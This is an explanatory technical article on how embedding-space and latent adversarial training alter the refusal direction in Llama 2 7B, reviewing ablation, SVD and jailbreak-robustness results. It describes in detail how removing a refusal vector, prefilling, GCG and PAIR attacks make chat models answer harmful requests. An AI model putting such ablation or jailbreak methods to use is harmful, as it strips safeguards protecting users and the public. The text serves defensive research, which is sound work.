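# How latent and embedding-space adversarial training change the way language models represent refusal

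## Background: refusal directions and adversarial training inside the network

Refusal is a chat model's behaviour of declining a request, typically one that its developers consider harmful. Developers add it by fine-tuning an already capable language model on requests paired with suitable replies, and it is easy to bypass or remove. Unusual wordings, optimised strings of characters and small amounts of further training have all made models comply with requests they had been trained to refuse. Adversarial training is one remedy. During training, a search algorithm (the "adversary") looks for perturbations that make the model fail, and the training process then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite them.

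Adversarial training of language models often disturbs vectors inside the network instead of the text. Embedding-space adversarial training, or embedding AT, disturbs the vectors that represent the input words. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, disturbs vectors deeper in the network. Researchers have used both to defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have found that refusal in ordinary chat models depends largely on a single direction in these internal vectors. Training that disturbs the vectors might therefore change how the model represents refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* by comparing three versions of Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from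 Meta.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B). A transformer, the standard architecture for chat models, keeps a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, first through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then through a feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its values part-way through the network hidden states, or activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

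A 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, gives a rough picture of how representations change across a model's layers. Early layers hold something close to the individual tokens, middle layers hold more abstract features, and late layers prepare the output. The post hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

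The full paper, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both predictions on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To find the feature they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

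r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This difference in means gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the candidate that best suppressed and induced refusal on separate validation prompts while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. The selected vector, called a refusal vector, is an estimate of the refusal direction computed from one particular model. The refusal direction is the line in the residual stream along which harmful and harmless activations differ, and removing it suppresses refusal.

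The removal is called directional ablation. Write r̂ for the refusal vector scaled to length one and x for an activation. The new activation is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is a number that measures how much of x lies along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x along r̂, which the formula subtracts from x.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with a mean harmful activation of (5, 5) and a mean harmless activation of (2, 1). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful mean, r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so its component along r̂ is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Ablation subtracts this component and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless mean, r̂ᵀx = 2, and ablation leaves (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The two means end up at the same point because they differed only along r̂. Individual prompts can also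 differ in other directions. A harmful prompt at (6, 3), for example, ends up at (2.4, −1.8), and if later layers can still detect harmfulness from what remains, the model may still refuse.

Adding the vector (3, 4) to the harmless mean (2, 1) gives (5, 5), so a harmless prompt now looks, on average, like a harmful one. Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it came from, but they ablated the direction at every layer and token position so that no later layer could write the component back.

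Both predictions held. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. A change to the weights equivalent to ablation barely affected scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, though accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

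The effect of removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the ablated model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, a comparable model from Alibaba, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. A refusal rate measured in Llama 2 after ablation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the system prompt was present.

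The usual refusal score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model whose output has become nonsense is scored as compliant. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from a classifier that judges whether the answer is harmful.

They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to extract the direction, and they allow that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could name. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later findings that complicate the picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, which they read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, which they read after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed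 a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals over missing information or ability. Several refusal components remained after ablation. The single direction is best taken as a strong first approximation. It is usable for measurement, but how much of refusal it carries has to be determined for each model, and training could change the answer.

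### Adversarial training inside the network

Adversarial training is straightforward in image recognition because the gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and the adversary can adjust all the pixels accordingly. Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed slightly in this way. A search over text has to swap tokens and test the results, which is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimised text suffixes, needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for every adversarial example. The paper's own attack on the embeddings needed 10 of each.

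Embeddings are ordinary vectors of real numbers, so gradients work on them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that one can regard the embeddings as the network's first latent state, which makes embedding AT and LAT the same procedure at different depths. Let x be a prompt, y the response the developer wants, L the loss (high when the model gives y a low probability), θ the weights, and δ the perturbation. Let E be the step that looks up embeddings and F the rest of the network. Embedding AT then solves

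min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( F(E(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

For LAT, cut the network at a chosen layer, with f for everything up to the cut and g for everything after it:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

The inner maximization chooses the adversary's perturbation, and the outer minimization updates the model's weights. The L2 budget ε caps the perturbation's Euclidean length; without a cap, the adversary could replace the activation with anything. Xhonneux and colleagues give each token its own budget, and Casper and colleagues also clip perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search out of regions the model never uses.

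In a training step on a harmful request that the model should refuse, the model first processes the request up to the chosen layer. With the weights frozen, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves δ a short way in the direction that makes the refusal less likely. If δ is longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to length ε. It repeats these two steps several times (ten in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues). Then, with δ fixed, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights and updates them once to make the refusal more likely despite δ. It discards δ and starts with a new one on the next batch. After training, the model runs without any perturbation.

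In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers produce a refusal based only on the component along r̂, and let ε = 1. The search then finds δ = −r̂, which moves the harmful mean from (5, 5) to (4.4, 4.2) and reduces its component along r̂ from 7 to 6. The weight update must then make the model refuse when this component is 6. It could do so by moving harmful activations further along r̂ or by giving the later layers other information to use, and the objective doesn't favor either.

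LAT optimises its perturbations, although some papers describe them as noise. Abbas and colleagues call LAT "noise-based training", and they initially hypothesised that the noise would disperse the refusal feature. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector of length ε typically has a component of only about ε/64 along r̂, whereas an optimised perturbation can lie entirely along r̂ if the loss rises fastest in that direction. The scattering effect of noise is therefore no reason to expect LAT to scatter refusal. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random latent perturbations of the same size. LAT at a well-chosen layer usually gave the better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, clearly for images and less uniformly for text classification.

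The adversary in these objectives is untargeted: any failure to produce y will do, including gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific goal. Each training example now carries a harmful completion ỹ as well as the refusal y, and the inner problem becomes

min over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ )

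In targeted LAT, the maximum becomes a minimum because the adversary now tries to make one particular bad answer likely. For jailbreak robustness, the outer update raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful completion. The researchers perturbed four layers spread through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B), each with its own perturbation budget. They perturbed only the prompt positions because the adversary and the model train on different completions. In their comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT under some attacks and much worse under others.

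Whether adversarial training is targeted or untargeted does not depend on the choice of layer. The embedding AT of Xhonneux and colleagues is targeted in the same way. Abbas and colleagues' comparison uses an embedding-trained Llama 2 from the framework of Casper and colleagues, which is untargeted, so results for one method do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Robustness to jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

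Both families defended well against jailbreaks in their first reports. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a combination of refusal training, embedding AT and targeted LAT. This cut the success rate of prefilling, an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG, which appends an optimised string to the prompt, from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone cut these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so LAT accounts for only part of the gain. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small models with two embedding methods: CAT, which adds a set of ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness, and CAPO, which replaces that set by scoring the model against its original version. On Zephyr 7B, a chat model with little safety training, an automated rewriting attack called PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, which used about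 299 times as much computation. As a control, they fine-tuned the Gemma model with CAPO's objective but no perturbations, and robustness did not improve.

The weakness of these methods is that they train the model on perturbed embeddings that generally match no real token, so nobody could type them. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first paraphrasing the harmful request in the style of persuasive jailbreaks, then searching for an embedding perturbation around the paraphrase. It also proposes a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one attack in a varied set succeeds. On Zephyr 7B, that share was 70% after CAT and 15% after MixAT. The paper's two retrained LAT models scored 97.5% and 52.5%, but the one at 52.5% had fallen to 22.9% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%, so it is hardly a fair example of LAT. On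 Llama 3 8B, the checkpoint released by LAT's developers scored 40%, compared with 82.5% for CAT.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which leaves the perturbations as they are and changes how the losses combine. It weights each adversarial example in proportion to exp(loss/τ) rather than equally, so that the examples the model handles worst dominate the update, and it adjusts τ during training. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate against a CAPO-trained Mistral 7B fell from 44.1% to 20.6% with WARDEN. The method can also cause over-refusal. One Llama 3 8B variant reached 0% attack success but answered only 65% of plainly harmless queries. The evaluation used 40 harmful requests, so for most of the attacks a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 points.

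That study's Llama 2 7B results are especially relevant because the direct evidence about refusal representations comes from this model. CAT barely changed the average attack success rate, which was 11.25% without any defence and 10.63% after CAT, while CAPO reduced it to zero. Llama 2 7B already had heavy safety training, and embedding AT does not reliably add much to it. There was no theoretical account of why embedding AT should help against text attacks until Fu and Wang (2026) proved a bound on the error under attack in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Their proof covers simplified linear transformers on regression tasks and does not involve refusal. The bound shrinks as the embedding budget grows, and it depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix (how strongly the matrix stretches different directions).

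### What could happen to refusal

The success rates above count only harmful answers, and very different internal changes could improve them. Casper and colleagues also did not design LAT to stop attackers with access to the latent space. They state that they perturb latents to protect against unexpected inputs. Directional ablation requires access to the latent space, has no limit on the size of the perturbation, and acts on every layer at once. Success against bounded perturbations at one early layer therefore does not guarantee robustness to ablation, and some researchers have since trained with the refusal direction itself as the perturbation.

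Adversarial training could make refusal more concentrated, so that harmful and harmless activations differ along fewer directions than before. One test is to compute the difference between a harmful and a harmless activation for many pairs of prompts, then measure the share of the total squared length that lies along the leading one or two directions. A larger share than in the baseline model, Llama-2-7B-chat with only its original safety training, would indicate concentration.

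Refusal might instead become more resistant to ablation. This can be tested by computing each model's own refusal vector, removing it, and counting how often the model still refuses harmful requests. A higher refusal rate than the baseline model's, under the same system prompt and with answers that remain coherent, would show resistance. This could happen even if refusal is concentrated in one direction, because the share of squared length describes where activations differ, while the effect of ablation depends on which of those differences the later layers use. A model could have a large difference along one direction and base its refusals partly on a small difference along another.

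The third outcome is relocation, in which refusal comes to depend on a different part of the network. Researchers can test for this by extracting a vector at each layer and ablating it at that same layer. A change in which layer's ablation reduces refusal most would suggest relocation. Relocation can be mistaken for resistance to ablation if a researcher always takes the vector from layer 14 because that layer worked best in the baseline model. A model whose refusal has moved to layer 20 will then seem to resist ablation only because the vector came from the wrong layer.

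## Measuring how many dimensions refusal occupies

Researchers can use recorded activations alone to test whether refusal has become more concentrated, without intervening in the model. Abbas and colleagues ran this test on three versions of Llama 2 7B and presented the results in a poster at a 2025 ICLR workshop. In the LAT version, the top two directions accounted for about three quarters of the measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about half in the other two versions.

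### Three versions of Llama 2 7B

Abbas and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original model, for each of the two non-baseline versions. They trained one adapter with embedding AT and the other with LAT at layer 4 of 32, using Casper and colleagues' published code for both.

The choice of layer 4 also came from Casper and colleagues, who had compared layers and chosen a fairly early one for transformers. In their Llama 2 experiments, they measured how well a model forgot undesirable text and trojans, which are planted trigger words that set off a nonsensical reply. They did not test jailbreaks, so their results give no particular reason to think layer 4 is the best place to strengthen refusal.

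Abbas and colleagues name the code but not the dataset, so it is unclear what data the adapters were trained on. Casper and colleagues had used two datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat: Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, which pairs preferred with rejected chat responses, and BeaverTails, a set of prompts and completions labeled harmful or harmless. In each experiment, they first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight trojans mixed in, to give it behavior to unlearn. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples under embedding AT, LAT or random latent perturbations.

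Abbas and colleagues may have reused all of this, only the second stage, or other data altogether. If they kept the first stage, the LAT model was trained on undesirable text before the adversarial training began, which may already have weakened its original safety training. In the second stage, the adversary raises the loss on the answers labelled desirable in the dataset, which need not be refusals. The choice of dataset can also change which method works better. Casper and colleagues found that LAT removed the same eight trojans better than embedding AT with the Anthropic data, but worse with BeaverTails.

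### From prompt pairs to components

For the comparison, Abbas and colleagues took 100 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and paired each with a prompt from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference vector for each pair:

dᵢ = (activation on harmful prompt i) − (activation on harmless prompt i)

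The average of the 100 difference vectors is the difference in means, the usual refusal vector. Averaging throws away how the pairs vary, whereas singular value decomposition, or SVD, keeps that information. Put the difference vectors into a matrix D, one per row, so that D has 100 rows and 4,096 columns. SVD factors the matrix as

D = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are directions in the residual stream. Each has length one and lies at right angles to all the others. Σ contains the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction, and U records how much each pair contributes. The direction v₁ is the one along which the difference vectors have the largest total squared component:

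σ₁² = max over ‖v‖₂ = 1 of Σᵢ (dᵢᵀv)²

The direction v₂ has the largest total among all directions at right angles to v₁, and so on for up to 100 components. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the difference vectors, so the explained variance of component k is

pₖ = σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference in means was (3, 4). Suppose it came from two pairs with difference vectors (1.4, 5.2) and (4.6, 2.8). Each has squared length 29, for a total of 58. Each has a component of 5 along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), which accounts for 25 + 25 = 50 of the total. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), their components are 2 and −2, which account for the remaining 8. The first component therefore explains 50/58, or 86%, of the total, and the second explains 14%.

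Stable rank turns such shares into a rough count of directions. It is the total of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, which makes it the reciprocal of the first share:

stable rank = Σⱼ σⱼ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁

In the example it is 58/50 = 1.16. It would be 1 if all 100 difference vectors lay on the same line, and 100 if they were equally long and all at right angles to each other. The table gives the shares that Abbas and colleagues report, with the remaining columns calculated from them.

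| Model | First component | Second component | First two together | Stable rank | Second share ÷ first share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.43% | 4.76% | 54.19% | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| Embedding AT | 43.76% | 4.79% | 48.55% | 2.29 | 0.11 |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% | about 1.85 | 0.37 |

The stable ranks in the table describe the difference between harmful and harmless prompts only if D was uncentred. Some SVD procedures first centre the data by subtracting the average row from every row, and Abbas and colleagues do not state whether theirs did. In the two-pair example, centring would subtract (3, 4) from both difference vectors and leave (−1.6, 1.2) and (1.6, −1.2). The first component would then explain 100%, but it would be perpendicular to the refusal direction, which centring would have removed. The baseline's steep drop from 49% to 5% makes it likely that D was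 uncentred, because a large average difference produces one dominant component like this. The paper also does not state which layer was used for the decomposition, but it was probably layer 14, where Abbas and colleagues computed their refusal vectors.

All three stable ranks are typical. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports values of around 1 to 3 for refusal activations measured relative to benign ones, although its samples of 60 examples allowed much higher values. It also links stable rank to the effect of ablation. The differences between the three Llama models are small by comparison, and Abbas and colleagues give confidence intervals for their refusal rates but not for the shares.

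The second component's share rises from about 5% to about 20% under LAT, which is by far the largest change in the table and the one that most needs explaining. The first component's share doesn't set LAT apart, because it moves less under LAT (about 4.6 percentage points above the baseline) than under embedding AT (5.7 points below), which Abbas and colleagues describe as leaving the structure much as it was. An early write-up of the same experiments gives the 49% to embedding AT and the 44% to the baseline, so it is uncertain which way embedding AT moved the first share.

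### Concentrated or distributed

The early write-up described refusal under LAT as "more distributed", whereas the paper describes it as more concentrated, based on the same numbers. LAT is the most concentrated of the three models by the first component's share, the first two components' combined share, and stable rank. But it is the most distributed by the ratio of the second component's share to the first's, which is more than a third under LAT and about a tenth in the other models. Stable rank doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the first component's share. If the LAT model's second component fell from 20% to 5% and the other 15 points were spread over dozens of small components, its stable rank would still be 1.85.

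Another common statistic counts the components needed to reach a chosen share of the total. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) calls this count the effective rank:

K = the smallest m for which p₁ + … + pₘ ≥ τ

With the threshold τ at 70%, the LAT model has an effective rank of 2. The baseline's is at least 6, because its first two components reach 54.19% and each later one can add at most 4.76 points. By the same reasoning, embedding AT's is at least 7. These ranks agree with the paper's description, but they depend on the threshold. *The Geometry of Harmfulness* applied the measure to the directions of a set of harmfulness classifiers, and at a threshold of 95%, one component was enough in every layer but one. For another set of classifiers, trained after removing what the original ones had used, one component wasn't enough in any layer at 95%, and it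 was enough in all of them only when the threshold was lowered to 84%.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a threshold of 80% to compare refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests had a larger leading component and needed fewer components to reach the threshold, but a larger leading component doesn't always mean that fewer are needed. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the baseline needs at least 8 components to reach 80%, and embedding AT needs at least 9. The LAT model's first two components leave it 6 points short, and their shares alone don't show whether it would need one more component or a dozen small ones.

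It is therefore fair to describe the LAT result as "concentrated in two directions", provided this refers to the differences between these particular prompts. The paper also makes the stronger claim that refusal under LAT "can be better approximated by a single vector". This claim rests on a modest rise in the first direction's share, from 49.43% to about 54%, in one training run.

### Separability across layers

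Before running the SVD, Abbas and colleagues examined how well each model separates harmful from harmless prompts by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to last-token activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. PCA subtracts the average from the activations and then applies the same kind of decomposition. They plotted each prompt as a point along the two leading components. In the LAT model, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more than in the other two models and separated only in later layers.

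Abbas and colleagues attribute the overlap to noise that LAT introduced into the hidden layers. But the finished model runs without perturbations, so any extra overlap has to come from changed weights. Changed weights would also explain why the overlap appears at layer 2, before the perturbation at layer 4, because training also updates the earlier layers.

The plots are weak evidence about separability. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, whatever the cause, and the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not be among the first two. Two groups can overlap completely in such a plot and still lie far apart along a third component. A better test would project the activations onto the difference in means at each layer and divide the gap between the groups by their spread, using prompts that weren't used to compute the direction.

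The plots also seem to conflict with the SVD result. Abbas and colleagues took the reduced separability as a sign that no single direction would capture refusal well, but then found a larger first component. LAT may delay the separation, so that it is poor at layer 8 and complete by layer 14, which the plots skip. Alternatively, some of the variation that grew under LAT may have little to do with harmfulness, which would both raise the leading components' shares and blur the two groups.

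### What else the components could contain

The second possibility deserves attention because of how Abbas and colleagues paired their prompts. In their example, they pair a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for three tips on staying healthy. These prompts differ in harmfulness, but also in subject and in the form of the expected answer (code or a short list), and the difference vector includes all of these differences. Because the subjects vary across the 100 pairs, their contributions partly cancel in the average, but not in the SVD, which sums squares.

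This matters most for the second component, v₂. If v₁ points in the same direction as the difference in means, the difference vectors average exactly zero along v₂, because v₂ is perpendicular to v₁. Harmful prompts would then lie above their harmless partners along v₂ in some pairs and below them in others, as in the two-pair example, where the perpendicular components were 2 and −2. Real data will not match this exactly, but when v₁ is close to the difference in means, v₂ mostly describes how the pairs differ from one another. It could reflect different kinds of harmful request that the model refuses on different grounds, or whether a prompt asks for code.

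A few unusual pairs could also produce a large component. If 5 of the 100 difference vectors were three times as long as the rest, they would account for 32% of the total squared length (45 of 140 units). Plotting each pair's position along v₂ would show this, as would randomly re-pairing the harmful and harmless prompts many times and checking whether the second component's share stays near 20%.

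Closer matching would remove some of the ambiguity. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors (trojans) from language models, uses a classifier to sort a model's responses to harmful prompts into refusals and compliant answers. It then pairs each refusal with a compliant answer to a different prompt in the same subcategory of harm. The two prompts in a pair have roughly the same subject, but the model refused only one of them. The method keeps the difference in means as one direction and adds the three leading singular vectors of the 100 paired differences. This comparison needs compliant answers to harmful prompts, so it is harder to make for a model that refuses nearly everything. Where it is possible, it isolates refusal better than a contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca, in which harmfulness and refusal change together.

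All three models received the same prompts, so unmatched prompts cannot by themselves explain the difference between the models. The LAT model represents the prompts differently, but Abbas and colleagues did not train an adapter on the same data without perturbations, so the additional fine-tuning might be the cause. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* notes among its limitations that fine-tuning can substantially reorganise a model's internal representations. The embedding AT adapter is a partial control. If it was trained on the same data as the LAT adapter, the data alone probably does not explain the second component, which stayed below 5% under embedding AT. Training another adapter with random perturbations at layer 4, as in Casper and colleagues' comparison, would separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of disturbing the layer.

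### Variance and causal directions

Even if better-matched prompts and the missing adapters confirmed the result, the shares would not show which differences affect whether the model refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, rather than activation differences, to search for directions that control refusal. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, and the ablation left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

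They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone consists of every combination of a set of basis vectors with weights that are zero or positive:

{ λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ : λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

In two dimensions, the cone with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. The weights can't be negative because reversing a refusal vector would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues kept the basis vectors at right angles so that the search couldn't return the same direction several times. They then sampled 256 vectors from each cone to check that those inside it worked too. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, more quickly in small models than in large ones, so there is no clear cutoff at five.

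In their most informative experiment for the SVD result, they looked for a refusal vector at right angles to the difference in means and found one. Harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along such a vector, so the usual extraction method would miss it. A direction can therefore control refusal without contributing to the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

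Being at right angles does not make two directions independent, however. Ablating the new vector in early layers also reduced how strongly the difference in means appeared in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions together. Part of its effect could thus have come from suppressing the familiar refusal direction indirectly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ satisfy it if, at every layer, ablating λ leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and μ unchanged, and ablating μ does the same for λ. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

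Several refusal directions met this condition approximately, although each new one tended to be weaker than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal further, and ablating four suppressed it more than ablating the difference-in-means vector alone. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. All the searches used the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated using the difference-in-means vector, so the method may miss mechanisms that behave differently. They did not test Llama 2 or any model with latent adversarial training. Their results still make it unsafe to read two large SVD components as two refusal mechanisms, because a model could have more or fewer mechanisms than large components.

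*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similar mismatch between the geometry of refusal directions and their effects. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of these directions to the activations had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed in wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

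To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They looked for features that were active more often when the model refused a harmful request than when it answered a harmless one. A small number of these features recurred across the kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of a shared refusal signal and features for particular styles and subjects.

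Distinct directions that share a common core can still produce a dominant first component. If 11 unit vectors have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 between every pair, their first SVD component explains 6/11, or 54.5%, of the total squared length, and each of the other ten explains 4.5%. The stable rank is 1.83. These figures resemble the baseline's 49.43% followed by 4.76%, although the 11 vectors represent averages over many prompts, while Abbas and colleagues used single pairs. One would expect the first component to explain about half if there were a single refusal direction with some noise around it, or if there were 11 distinct directions with a common core.

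Ablation distinguished the core from the individual directions more clearly than the geometry did. On test prompts from all the categories, ablating a direction from a single category turned at most 14.1% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals into answers, while ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1%. The mixed direction also did best in Qwen 7B (87.1%) and Llama 3 8B (69.5%), although some single-category directions were much stronger in those models than in Gemma, with one reaching 73.5% in Qwen. So the choice of prompts affects how much of refusal an extracted vector captures. The shares in Abbas and colleagues' study come from AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, and they may not apply to refusals made for reasons other than safety.

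The second component under LAT could help control refusal, affect only its wording, or do neither. Ablating v₁ and v₂ separately and then together, with random directions for comparison, would help distinguish these possibilities. If ablating both lowered the refusal rate much further than ablating v₁ alone, refusal under LAT would be causally two-dimensional. Abbas and colleagues ablated only difference-in-means vectors, which probably left most of v₂ in place. The LAT model nevertheless refused no more often than the baseline after ablation of its own refusal vector, which is some evidence that v₂ has little effect on whether the model refuses.

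## Removing refusal vectors within and between the trained models

Abbas and colleagues also tested how often their three Llama 2 models refused harmful requests after a refusal vector was removed. They first removed the vector computed from each model itself, then swapped some of the vectors between models. Removing the LAT model's vector suppressed refusal more than removing the baseline model's vector, whichever model they removed it from. But when they removed the same vector from all three models, the LAT model refused most often.

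### Refusal rates after ablation

Abbas and colleagues took each vector from layer 14 and ablated it at all 32 layers and every token position. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests: 420 from AdvBench that they had not used to compute the vectors, and 100 that they had generated with GPT-4. They first tried to detect refusals by keyword, but found this unreliable and read the completions themselves. In a 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, keyword matching misclassified a compliant answer about dumping hazardous waste as a refusal because it contained the phrase "cannot be overstated".

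Human readers can also disagree, since an evasive answer could count either way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, had two people label 1,200 responses without knowing which model had produced them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues don't report using a second reader or hiding the model's identity, so differences of a few points could partly reflect how the reader judged borderline answers.

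The table shows the percentage of the 520 requests that each model refused after ablation, with the published 95% confidence intervals. "Own" marks a vector computed from the same model.

| Model | Embedding AT vector removed | Baseline vector removed | LAT vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | not tested | 20.38% (16.91–23.85), own | 10.77% (8.10–13.44) |
| Embedding AT | 38.08% (33.91–42.25), own | 24.04% (20.37–27.71) | 13.65% (10.71–16.59) |
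| LAT | not tested | 25.77% (22.03–29.51) | 16.92% (13.71–20.13), own |

### Separating the vector from the model

Comparing the models, each with only its own vector removed, changes the model and the vector at the same time. In that comparison, embedding AT looks like the best defence and LAT the worst. Each row of the table keeps the model fixed and changes the vector, and each column does the reverse.

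Removing the LAT vector instead of the baseline vector lowers refusal by 9.6 points in the baseline model, 10.4 in the embedding AT model and 8.8 in the LAT model. The LAT model refuses 5.4 points more than the baseline model when the baseline vector is removed from both, and 6.2 points more when the LAT vector is removed from both. The effects of model and vector are close to additive. Assigning each model a fixed level of refusal and each vector a fixed strength reproduces all six rates in the last two columns to within 0.4 points. The LAT vector is about equally strong in all three models, with no sign that it works especially well on the LAT model.

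Abbas and colleagues called the LAT model the most robust of the three in their early write-up, but more vulnerable to its own vector in the paper's abstract. Both descriptions can hold because the result depends on which vector is removed. With the baseline vector removed, the baseline model's refusal rate is 20.38% and the LAT model's is 25.77%, about 5 points higher. Removing the LAT model's own vector instead lowers its rate by about 9 points, to 16.92%, because that vector is stronger. Each model is then without its own vector, and the LAT model's rate is 3.5 points below the baseline model's.

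The relevant figure for a released model's security is its refusal rate under the most effective vector an attacker could obtain. Among the vectors tested, the LAT vector is the most effective against every model. The LAT model refuses most often under it, at 16.92%, compared with 13.65% for embedding AT and 10.77% for the baseline. As for how the models represent refusal, the columns show how much each model depends on one fixed direction, the rows show how well each model's activations estimate an effective direction, and LAT appears to have changed both.

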